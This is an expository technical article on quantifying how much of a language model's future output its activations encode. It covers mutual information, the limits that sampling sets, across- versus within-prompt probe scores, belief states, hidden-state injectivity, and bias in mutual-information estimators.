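# Measuring how much of a language model's future behavior its current state encodes

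## What it means for a state to encode future behavior

A language model writes text by repeatedly computing probabilities for what comes next. In doing so, it produces many internal values, called activations, that don't appear in the text. An outside observer can often use these values to predict what the model will do later, such as which word it will write several positions ahead, what final answer it will give to a problem, how long its reply will be, or whether it will fail a long task. Measuring how much of the model's future behavior its current state encodes means quantifying how well the activations predict that behavior. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the measure, because the same probe (a small model trained to predict something from activations) can score 0.85 when the evaluation compares different prompts and 0.50, equivalent to guessing, when it compares repeated runs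 of one prompt.

### From tokens to the complete state

The unit of text is the *token*, a word or a fragment of one. Given the tokens so far, $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the model computes a probability $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs from the same prompt give the same text. *Random sampling* draws a token according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five, and repeated runs from the same prompt usually give different texts.

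To get from the text to the probabilities, the model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each of the model's *layers* then revises these vectors in turn, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a text of 100 tokens produces 2,800 hidden states.

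A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to and including its own position, so the model can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens. For each token and layer, it stores *keys* and *values*, which are vectors used at later positions, in a key-value cache. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats this cache as a state in the systems-theory sense, meaning that the next cache depends only on the current cache and the incoming token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the keys and values are fixed functions of the hidden states. When they discarded the cache and recomputed it, six models each generated the same 30 tokens as before under greedy decoding.

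The *complete state* is everything the model carries forward at a given moment, namely the cache and the hidden states at the latest position. Most probes read only one hidden state or a handful, which is a small part of it. According to figures from Qasim and colleagues, the cache of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model grows by 136 kilobytes per token, while one hidden state takes 5 kilobytes. After 1,000 tokens, the cache takes roughly 136 megabytes.

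### Entropy, mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. For a quantity $Y$ with possible values $y$,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The result is in bits. Natural logarithms would give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.722 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits.

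*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy of $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. It equals zero exactly when the two are independent, and it can never exceed $H(Y)$. The conditional version, $I(S;Y\mid X)$, is the reduction that $S$ brings for someone who already has $X$.

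The *data-processing inequality* is the theorem that computation cannot create information. If $Z$ is computed from $S$ by any procedure that has no other access to $Y$, then $I(Z;Y)\le I(S;Y)$. For example, a summary written only from a document may be easier to use than the document, but it contains no more information about the world.

### Why the bare question has a trivial answer

Write $T$ for the text so far, $S$ for the complete state and $F$ for everything the model will write. The state assigns a probability to every finite continuation, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, write the score of a continuation $y_1,\dots,y_n$ as

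$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid S, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The complete state $S$ determines the probability of every continuation, and the model computes $S$ from the past text $T$, so $I(S;F)=I(T;F)$. The state therefore encodes all the information that the past contains about the future $F$, a quantity known as predictive information. This holds for any model of this kind, including an untrained one with random weights, so it is not evidence that a model has learned anything, let alone that it looks ahead.

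Narrowing the question to a single hidden state does not fully solve the problem. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for almost all settings of a standard model's weights, different texts produce different hidden states at the last token, both before and after training. They also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two texts with the same hidden state. In principle, then, one vector identifies the whole text and therefore determines the model's distribution over everything that follows.

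This result has two limitations. The theorem concerns exact real numbers, and rounding can merge vectors that differ only slightly. More importantly, a text may still be hard to recover from a state that uniquely identifies it. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the hidden states at every position, and they left an efficient method that uses only the last one to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation, since a unique correct answer exists.

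A question with a non-trivial answer must therefore specify the part of the state, the *target* (the later behavior to predict) and the *horizon* (how far ahead it lies). Usually it must also specify the kind of reader, such as a linear probe. Pal and colleagues asked how well one hidden state of GPT-J-6B predicts the tokens up to three places beyond the next one. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to predict from two middle-to-late layers whether a model's final answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. A high value for one of these quantities implies little about the other.

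The data-processing inequality also limits any comparison with the visible text. Text, complete state, hidden state and probe output form a chain, and information about the future cannot increase along it. Hidden states therefore contain no information about later output that the text lacks, as Subhnil and colleagues point out. The state can still be easier to predict from, because the model has already done billions of arithmetic operations on the text, and a predictor that sees only words would have to redo the useful ones. The claim that the state predicts better than the text is true only for predictors of limited power, since a text-only predictor that contained a full copy of the model would do just as well.

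### The ceiling set by sampling

If we run a model many times on the same prompt with random sampling, every run has the same text and weights, and so the same complete state, before the first token. The runs begin to differ only when a random number generator outside the model draws that token. The state therefore determines the probability of each continuation but contains no information about which one a given run will produce.

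In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) replayed 20 prompts through the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma-4-31B-it, and the activations matched bit for bit. Among 4,800 test prompts, Sion found only seven where the two leading first tokens were so close that numerical error could swap them.

Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with its first token. For half the prompts it gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and for the other half it gives "no" a probability of 80%. Over all runs the two answers are equally common, so $H(Y)=1$ bit. Once the prompt is known, 0.722 bits of uncertainty remain, and

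$$I(X;Y)=1-0.722=0.278\ \text{bits}.$$

The best possible guess is the more likely answer for each prompt, which is right 80% of the time. The data-processing inequality implies that no probe on any part of the state, whatever its size or training data, can average above 80% accuracy or extract more than 0.278 bits about the answer. Within a single prompt, the state is constant, so it carries 0 bits about the answer.

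Small changes to the set-up move these figures a long way:

| Set-up | Entropy of the answer | Information in the state, all prompts | Information within one prompt | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, half the prompts 80% "yes", half 80% "no" | 1 bit | 0.278 bits | 0 bits | 80% |
| Greedy decoding, same prompts | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
| Sampling, every prompt 80% "yes" | 0.722 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 80% |
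| Sampling, but a first random word settles the answer; state read after that word | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.722 bits | 100% |

The first two set-ups have identical hidden states before the first token and differ only in the decoding rule, but the measured information more than triples between them. When every prompt has an 80% chance of "yes", a probe reaches 80% accuracy by always guessing "yes", without extracting any information. An accuracy figure therefore means very little without the base rate and the decoding rule.

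Results from greedy decoding need particular care because the prompt determines the whole output. The state before the first token already fixes the final answer, even if the model will write a thousand words of working first. Zhang and colleagues point out that restarting greedy decoding halfway through a greedy run must reproduce the rest of the original text, whatever the model's probabilities for the possible answers were at that point. Getting the same answer after a restart is therefore not evidence that the answer was already highly probable halfway through.

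The ceiling applies to predicting the outcome of an individual run, but a probe may still estimate the probability of that outcome well. Subhnil and colleagues prove both points. If a later event is still random given the text so far, no function of that text can recover it exactly. A probe trained on whether single runs were right or wrong would ideally output the probability of a correct answer given the probe's input. In the yes-or-no example, the perfect probe outputs 0.8 for one group of prompts and 0.2 for the other, so predicting the more likely outcome is still wrong in a fifth of all runs.

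### Prediction across prompts and within a prompt

For a complete state $S$ at any point in a run, which identifies the prompt $X$, the information about a target splits into two parts:

$$I(S;Y)=I(X;Y)+I(S;Y\mid X).$$

The first part is what the prompt alone determines, such as the difficulty of a problem. The second part is about how this particular run is going. It starts at zero and can grow only as the model processes tokens that differ from those in other runs.

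Most published scores mix information about a task's difficulty with information about the particular run. A common score is the AUROC. When the target is failure, it is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks that an AI agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs themselves and uses each task's failure rate as the risk score. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and the 18 pairs from the same task tie. Its AUROC is 0.90 overall but 0.5 within either task.

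In general the pooled score is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same prompt. With many prompts $w$ becomes tiny. In the agent data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues it was at most 0.07%, so the pooled score was in effect a measure of how well a predictor told tasks apart. In a data set with one run per prompt $w$ is zero, and no pooled score can reveal anything about within-prompt information.

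Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, applied this test to a result from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025). That paper reported that a linear probe needs only a few tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer will be correct. Bulut built a close equivalent of the experiment from public data, using 256 sampled solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems. After four tokens, the probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, in line with the original. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions to compare within each problem, the same probe scored 0.496, about chance, because it was detecting almost entirely which problem the model was solving.

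Other signals show the same gap. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found average within-task scores of 0.509 and 0.513 for probes on the early hidden states of two coding models. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that the logit gap, a measure of how certain the model is of each token, scored 0.801 on pairs of solutions to different questions but 0.583 on pairs of solutions to the same question.

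The within-prompt part may still be above zero. Bulut trained a probe to ignore differences between problems, and it scored at chance after four tokens but 0.556 after 32. The signal came mostly from three problems where failures were rare. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could rule out early within-task scores above roughly 0.554 for one of their two coding models, but could not rule out smaller effects. In a separate set of runs, the score of a predictor that used only the visible record rose from 0.509 after one turn of the agent to 0.598 after ten. Such a rise is expected if within-prompt information has to accumulate from the run itself.

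Across-prompt information helps decide which tasks should get more computing time, but not whether to abort a run in progress. In one simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before aborting runs became worthwhile.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

"The state encodes the model's future output" can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weaker one does not carry over to a stronger one.

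The weakest claim is that later output is *predictable* from the state. To support it, researchers need a probe that beats the base rate on prompts it was not trained on. They also need to state the decoding rule and whether the comparison is across prompts or within them, and to check that the probe did not simply learn the task through its own capacity. Control tasks with randomly assigned labels serve as that check.

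A second claim is that the state predicts later output *better than the visible text does*. Testing this requires a text-only baseline, which predicts the same target from the words without the activations, and the result depends heavily on how strong that baseline is. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* reports that its probe beat a baseline by more than 0.21 AUROC after eight tokens, but the baseline used only the text's length and the entropy of the next token, which carry little information about the question. Subhnil and colleagues gave their baseline eleven features of the written reasoning. Their probe scored 0.81 against the baseline's 0.77 or 0.78, a real difference but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance. A text baseline can also outperform the probe. Sion tried to decode a step on the path that a model had not chosen in a small symbolic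 maze, counting a success only when the probe was right in both of two related mazes. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of pairs, while a baseline that used simple text features and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. The probe's low score may be due to its own limitations at least as much as to what the hidden states encode.

The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information. Prediction cannot establish this, because a value may correlate with later output without helping to produce it. Testing the claim requires an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another and compares the outputs. Zhang and colleagues could recover a model's current preference between two answers from a single hidden state with a correlation of about 0.95, but pushing the activations along a direction fitted to that preference shifted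 it slightly and changed none of the final answers in a small test. A failed push does not prove that the model doesn't use the information, because the push may have missed the form in which the model holds it.

Like the question about encoding, this claim has a trivial version. Replacing the complete state of one run with that of another changes the continuation, because the complete state determines the probabilities of everything that follows. An intervention is informative if it changes only the part of the state that carries the prediction, and the later output changes in the way the altered part predicts.

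## Theory: how much of the future a state can contain

The complete state encodes all the information that a text's past contains about its future. The amount depends on the statistics of the text. Physicists worked out the general behavior of this quantity in the late 1990s, and for simple random sources, you can calculate it in a few lines of arithmetic.

### Predictive information and excess entropy

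Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, express predictive information, the mutual information between a sequence's past and its future, through the entropies of blocks of symbols. Take a source whose statistics stay the same over time, and let $H_n$ be the entropy of a block of $n$ consecutive symbols. A past of $n$ symbols and a future of $m$ symbols together form one block of $n+m$, so

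$$I(\text{past}_n;\text{future}_m)=H_n+H_m-H_{n+m}.$$

The formula is symmetric, so the last 100 symbols carry exactly as much information about the next 100 as the next 100 carry about the last 100.

In a long block, each further symbol adds close to a constant amount of entropy $h$. This is the entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains however much of the past one has read. We can therefore write the entropy of a block of $n$ symbols as $H_n = hn + E_n$, where $E_n$ is the remainder. The linear terms, which make up most of the entropy, cancel in the formula for predictive information. As the future extends without limit, the predictive information of a past of length $n$ tends to $E_n$.

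This leftover has a concrete meaning. Let $h_k$ be the uncertainty about a symbol for a reader who knows only the $k$ symbols before it. Adding up these uncertainties gives the block entropy, so

$$E_n=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(h_k-h).$$

$E_n$ is the total extra surprise of a reader who starts in the middle, compared with one who has read from the beginning. The extra surprise per symbol shrinks toward zero as context builds up, so $E_n$ must grow more slowly than $n$. The total entropy, by contrast, grows in proportion to $n$ unless the source is fully deterministic in the long run. Bialek and Tishby conclude in *Predictive Information* that the share of observed information relevant to the future falls to zero as the observation gets longer.

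Two extreme cases show how predictive information differs from randomness. A fair coin produces 1 bit of entropy per toss but has no predictive information. A sequence that repeats ABCD endlessly has an entropy rate of zero but 2 bits of predictive information, because one symbol reveals which of the four positions in the cycle the sequence has reached.

When $E_n$ levels off, complexity researchers call its limit the *excess entropy*, but $E_n$ can also keep growing. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion binary symbols in which symbols influenced one another. With a fixed influence between neighbors, $E_n$ stayed constant. When they redrew the strength of that influence every 400,000 symbols, $E_n$ grew logarithmically, because a longer sample allowed a better estimate of the current strength. When they also let distant symbols influence one another, with randomly redrawn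 strengths, $E_n$ grew as a power of $n$, because there were always more influences to learn from a longer sample. In general, $E_n$ grows as $(K/2)\log n$ for a source with $K$ unknown parameters, while power-law growth is typical of sources that no fixed number of parameters can describe.

### A chain with information about the future and no plan

Suppose a source emits two symbols, A and B, repeating its last symbol with probability 0.9 and switching with probability 0.1. Both symbols are equally common, so before any observation the next symbol has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the current symbol reduces the entropy to $-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1=0.469$ bits. The current symbol therefore carries 0.531 bits of information about the next one.

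The probability that the symbol $k$ steps ahead matches the current one is $(1+0.8^k)/2$, which gives the following values:

| Steps ahead | Probability of a match | Information in the current symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.531 bits |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.320 bits |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.198 bits |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.079 bits |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.008 bits |

A source that only flips a biased coin at every step can still show lookahead, defined as information about output later than the next token. A probe that reads only the source's current symbol can predict the fifth symbol ahead with 66% accuracy, against a base rate of 50%. Information about distant output can therefore be a side effect of persistence. A model that writes about whales now will probably mention the sea later for much the same reason.

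The values in the table overlap, so they cannot be added to get a total. The first two rows sum to 0.851 bits, but the current symbol carries only 0.531 bits about the *entire* future, which is the excess entropy of the chain. The values overlap because the current symbol carries information about later symbols only through the next one. Once the next symbol is known, the current symbol adds 0 bits about the fifth. A study of lookahead can likewise measure what a state reveals about a distant token beyond what the next token already reveals.

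In this chain, the predictive share of a block's entropy shrinks as the block gets longer. A block of 100 symbols has an entropy of 47.4 bits, of which only 0.531 bits, or about 1%, help predict what follows.

### Belief states

Someone predicting this chain needs only the last symbol and can forget the rest. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give the general definition of such a summary. A *belief state* is a function $b$ of the past text $T$ such that, for every bounded function $f$ of the future $F$,

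$$\mathbb{E}[f(F)\mid b]=\mathbb{E}[f(F)\mid T].$$

Whatever one wants to predict, $b$ does as well as the full past. Statisticians call this a sufficient statistic, and it implies $I(b;F)=I(T;F)$.

Suppose the two-state chain is hidden, and an observer hears only reports that name its current state correctly 80% of the time. The belief state is now the probability that the chain is in A, and this one number replaces the whole history of reports. At each step, the observer allows for a 10% chance that the chain has switched, then reweights the probability using the new report and its reliability. Starting from 0.5, the reports A, A, B move the belief to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.56. An observer who heard only the final B would put it at 0.20.

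A source of this kind, called a *hidden Markov model*, moves at random between unseen states and emits symbols that depend on them. Because researchers can calculate the correct belief state at every step, they can test whether a transformer's hidden states contain it. They may not. Teoh and colleagues point out that training on next-token prediction does not particularly encourage a transformer to compress the past into each hidden state, since its attention mechanism can look up earlier tokens.

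The closest fits come from small transformers trained directly on the source. In *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on the joint behavior of two simulated agents that responded to each other. Linear probes on the last layer explained at least 99.2% of the variance in the belief state for each agent on held-out data ($R^2 \geq 0.992$). The transformers kept the two beliefs in separate parts of the activation space, which takes fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. If the beliefs range over 3 and 6 possibilities, two separate distributions have 2 + 5 = 7 free numbers, compared with 17 for a joint distribution.

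Large pre-trained models also form belief states for sources first presented in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, fed six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They fitted linear probes to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the other 4,000. In the best layer, $R^2$ ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and sources. When they shuffled the belief states or replaced them with random ones, the probes scored extremely low.

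Two further controls in that study make the high scores less impressive but don't fully account for them. Balcells and colleagues also prompted the models with sequences that kept only a source's letter frequencies, or only its statistics for adjacent pairs. Probes recovered the belief states calculated from these simplified sequences surprisingly well for three of the four families of sources, so recent letters alone account for much of the fit. The real sequences still gave a higher $R^2$ in most cases. The other control addressed sources whose next-token probabilities already determine the belief state, where a linear probe can't show which of the two the activations encode. For two families designed to avoid this problem, the activations predicted the belief state better than the true next-token probabilities did. This is evidence that the activations contain information about the source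 beyond the next token, which the models obtained by inference about the source and without any plan.

It is less settled whether the models use these belief states. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one agent's belief with one from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one implied by the new belief, though this steering worked poorly for some other sources. Balcells and colleagues also shifted next-token predictions toward those implied by an inserted belief, but could not establish whether the part of the belief about later tokens affects any later prediction.

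Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found clear cases where a probe could read a belief that had no effect. With a slowly changing source and noisy symbols, probes recovered the belief well in the first layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, but replacing the entire activation there at the latest position did not redirect the prediction. The same replacement failed altogether in OLMo-2-1B. Dai and colleagues conclude that models approximate the ideal calculation with statistics over a short window of recent tokens. The results of Balcells and colleagues are compatible with this conclusion, since Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor limited to the last three to five letters.

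Natural-looking text gives much weaker fits. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), Jerpelea had one model write ordinary prose while pushing its activations along one of eight directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbor. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this prose encoded the ideal belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. Its probe identified the right direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model. A control transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognizing the current direction from recent words, and only about 0.08 comes from knowing how the direction tends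 to change.

### Why one hidden state can contain the whole prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues prove an injectivity theorem, which states that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token hidden states. They treat the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. For standard components, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for instance by making one attention head attend to the first token where they differ.

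Randomly initialized weights thus have probability zero of merging the pair. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many pairs, so the probability of merging any of them is also zero. Gradient descent preserves this result because its steps almost never map a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately.

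A single hidden state $s$ identifies the prompt $T$, so it carries all of the prompt's Shannon information, $I(s;T)=H(T)$, and as much information about the future $F$ as the prompt does, $I(s;F)=I(T;F)$. The hidden state therefore satisfies the formal definition of a belief state, but only in the way a verbatim copy of the prompt would. The experiments on belief states also show that a linear probe can read a compact summary from the hidden state.

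Shannon information alone therefore cannot distinguish planning from remembering. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, and one hidden state stores only the question while another already stores 408. The question determines the answer, so both states carry the same number of bits about it. The same equality holds between layers and between models that read the same text. The two states differ in how much computation a reader still needs to get the answer, and only a measure that limits what the reader can compute, such as usable information, can detect that difference.

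That work can be prohibitive. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze small language models and trained a decoder to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the last hidden state. The decoder recovered 5.0% to 5.5% of the tokens, barely more than the 4.7% from untrained models. With models trained to reproduce their input, it recovered 77% for one architecture and 34% for a transformer. The language-model figures are lower bounds, since a better decoder might recover more, but they suggest that little of the information the theorem guarantees is recoverable in practice.

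### What finite precision changes

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits. A token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 such tokens, there are more possible texts than states, so some texts must share a state. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so it can be much longer before it reaches this limit.

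For shorter texts, rounding may merge states that lie close together. Von Strauss shows that no two states in a set can merge if each moves by less than $m/2$, where $m$ is the distance between the closest two. For states of $d$ numbers, rounding each number to a grid with spacing below $m/\sqrt{d}$ therefore merges none of them. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states of 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and measured a minimum distance of 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Each state has 4,096 numbers, so none of these states merge if the spacing is below about 0.000016 in the first layer or 0.0097 in the last. Coarser rounding may also merge none, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

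In practice, collisions are rare. Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Storing the *weights* at 4 or 8 bits also produced no collisions. Rounding the *activations* is a harsher test because it changes the states directly. Von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

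Rounding allows the Shannon information to differ between layers and models, which exact arithmetic rules out. But the differences depend on how far apart the vectors are relative to the spacing of the rounding grid. A layer can score higher because it has computed the solution or only because its vectors are more spread out, so mutual information isn't a test for planning even at limited precision.

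### How information grows with length in natural text

The two-state chain reaches its full predictive information after one symbol, but natural text shows no such plateau at any length researchers have measured. In 1990, Hilberg used Claude Shannon's experiments with people guessing the next letter to argue that the entropy of text grows roughly as the square root of its length. Later authors restated the idea in terms of the mutual information between two adjacent stretches of length $n$, which should grow as $n^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

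Language models have made this testable over long stretches of text. The difference between a passage's log-probability with and without the preceding passage as context estimates the mutual information between the two. *L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) applied this method with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found power-law growth in mutual information across thousands of tokens in Wikipedia and in books from before 1919.

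They also warn against inferring this growth from the information between pairs of single tokens, which falls with distance, as it does in the two-state chain. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of random sequences in which this pairwise information falls at the same rate, but the information between adjacent halves grows as a power law in one family and only logarithmically in the other. Measuring how well a state predicts single tokens at increasing distances is therefore not enough to determine how much the state contains about the future as a whole.

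The longest measurements come from Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. They scored 500 books and 500 scientific documents with four open models and found that the information shared between earlier and later stretches of text grows as a power law in their length, over three orders of magnitude. The exponent was 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents, depending on the model. At an exponent of 0.63, doubling both stretches multiplies the shared information by about 1.55, so the amount per byte falls by 23%. The growth weakened when they shuffled chunks of the earlier text but left the nearest chunk in place, which shows that the order of the earlier text matters as well as its vocabulary.

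The exact exponents are uncertain. Lufkin and colleagues call their estimate a proxy, because the difference between two imperfect scores could be above or below the true information. An older estimate from file compression gave an exponent of about 0.95. Chen and colleagues consider that too high, but suspect that their own method gives values that are too low. One law also doesn't cover every kind of text. In computer code and formal proofs, the benefit of doubling the context stayed flat or rose at first before declining, and Lufkin and colleagues did not fit a power law to it.

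A state cannot carry more information about the future than it has bits, so this growth means that a belief state for natural text must get larger as the text gets longer. Chen and colleagues formulate this as a condition on architectures, requiring the memory that a model carries forward to grow at least as fast as the information between adjacent stretches of text. A transformer's key-value cache meets this condition easily because it grows in proportion to the text. A memory of fixed size, including any single hidden state, will eventually be too small if the power law continues.

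## Theory: why mutual information is hard to estimate

For the two-state chain, mutual information can be calculated from known probabilities. With a language model, researchers know the probability of every next token, but not how often each hidden state occurs or how often it accompanies a particular answer many tokens later. They must estimate the mutual information from a sample of runs, each with one reading of the state and one target. All the available methods are biased, and the bias can be larger than the effect under study.

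### Counting

The simplest method works when both variables take a limited number of values. Researchers can bring hidden states into this form by replacing each one with a code, such as the number of the closest of 256 reference vectors. They then count how often each code $X$, each target value $Y$ and each pair occurs, treat these frequencies as probabilities, and compute

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y).$$

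This is the *plug-in* estimator. Its errors come from the three entropies, each of which it underestimates on average because sampling noise tends to make a distribution look more uneven than it is. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the observed frequencies from ten tosses give less than 1 bit unless exactly five land heads.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of this error. In a sample of $N$, the observed frequency of a value with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)/N$. The function $-p\ln p$ has second derivative $-1/p$, so to second order this noise lowers the value's contribution to the estimated entropy by $(1-p)/(2N)$ on average. The probabilities of all $K$ values add up to 1, so these reductions make the estimated entropy too low by about $(K-1)/(2N)$ nats on average.

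With $K_x$ codes and $K_y$ target values there are $K_xK_y$ possible pairs, so the joint entropy has by far the largest error. The formula subtracts that entropy, which turns its downward error into an upward one. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three terms:

$$-\frac{K_x-1}{2N}-\frac{K_y-1}{2N}+\frac{K_xK_y-1}{2N}=\frac{(K_x-1)(K_y-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats}.$$

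Dividing the bias by $\ln 2$ converts it from nats to bits. With 256 codes and 64 target values, the bias is 0.116 bits at 100,000 samples and 0.012 bits at a million. The bias at 100,000 samples is larger than the 0.079 bits that the current symbol of the two-state chain carries about the fifth symbol ahead.

Repeating the experiment does not reveal the bias. If the variables are independent, $2N$ times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(K_x-1)(K_y-1)$ degrees of freedom. For $K_x = 256$ codes, $K_y = 64$ values and $N = 100{,}000$ samples, this implies a standard deviation of 0.0013 bits, so every repetition would give roughly 0.116 bits even though the true value is zero.

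The standard remedy, the *Miller–Madow* correction, subtracts the calculated bias. The correction matters most when the true information is small. In an insurance example by Bâ, a driver's age class carries 0.0097 nats of information about claim severity, while the bias at 100 samples is 0.03 nats.

The correction assumes that every pair of values can occur. If the code fully determines the target, only $K_x$ pairs are possible, the errors in $H(X)$ and $H(X,Y)$ cancel, and the remaining bias is downward, at $-(K_y-1)/(2N)$. Subtracting the usual correction would then lower an estimate that is already slightly too low.

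The correction also requires many more samples than possible pairs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) notes that if the sample grows only in proportion to the number of values, the worst-case error of an entropy estimate never goes to zero, with or without the correction. The best alternative estimators are better by only a logarithmic factor, performing about as well with $n$ samples as the plug-in estimator does with $n\ln n$.

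*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows what happens to network states when samples are too few. ReLU units output zero for any negative input, so the pattern of active and inactive units provides a ready-made code for the network's state. The study used counts to estimate how much information this pattern carries about the class of the input, and grouped the results by the number of distinct patterns per sample:

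| Distinct patterns per sample | Plug-in estimate | Standard deviation between training runs | Gap to the target's entropy | After Miller–Madow correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1.439 bits | 0.148 bits | 1.698 bits | 1.325 bits |
| Above 0.3 | 2.586 bits | 0.025 bits | 0.146 bits | −1.153 bits |
| Above 0.9 | 2.941 bits | 0.002 bits | 0.004 bits | −2.462 bits |

When almost every sample has its own pattern, the pattern identifies the sample and therefore its class. The estimated mutual information then rises to the entropy of the target regardless of what the network has learned, and its variance is lowest where its bias is greatest. The Miller–Madow correction fails visibly here because it gives a negative estimate, and mutual information cannot be negative. Three more elaborate corrections failed less noticeably. In the last group, they left the estimate within 0.07 bits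 of the target's entropy because they adjusted $H(X)$ and $H(X,Y)$ by nearly equal amounts.

Different prompts almost always produce different hidden states, so estimating mutual information by counting raw vectors from different prompts would return the entropy of the observed targets, even for an untrained model. Studies that rely on counting therefore first compress the states into a small number of codes.

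Researchers can check the bias directly by shuffling, which means randomly reassigning the targets among the runs and computing the estimate again. Shuffling keeps each variable's frequencies but makes the true information zero, so the average estimate over many shuffles measures the bias under independence. In the example with 256 codes, this average should be about 0.116 bits. Subtracting it from the original estimate corrects the bias only approximately, because the bias can differ when the variables are dependent.

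Shuffling targets across all prompts removes every dependence, including the part that arises because some prompts are harder than others. Shuffling them only among runs of the same prompt preserves that part, so if the original estimate is higher than the shuffled ones, that is evidence of information about the individual run.

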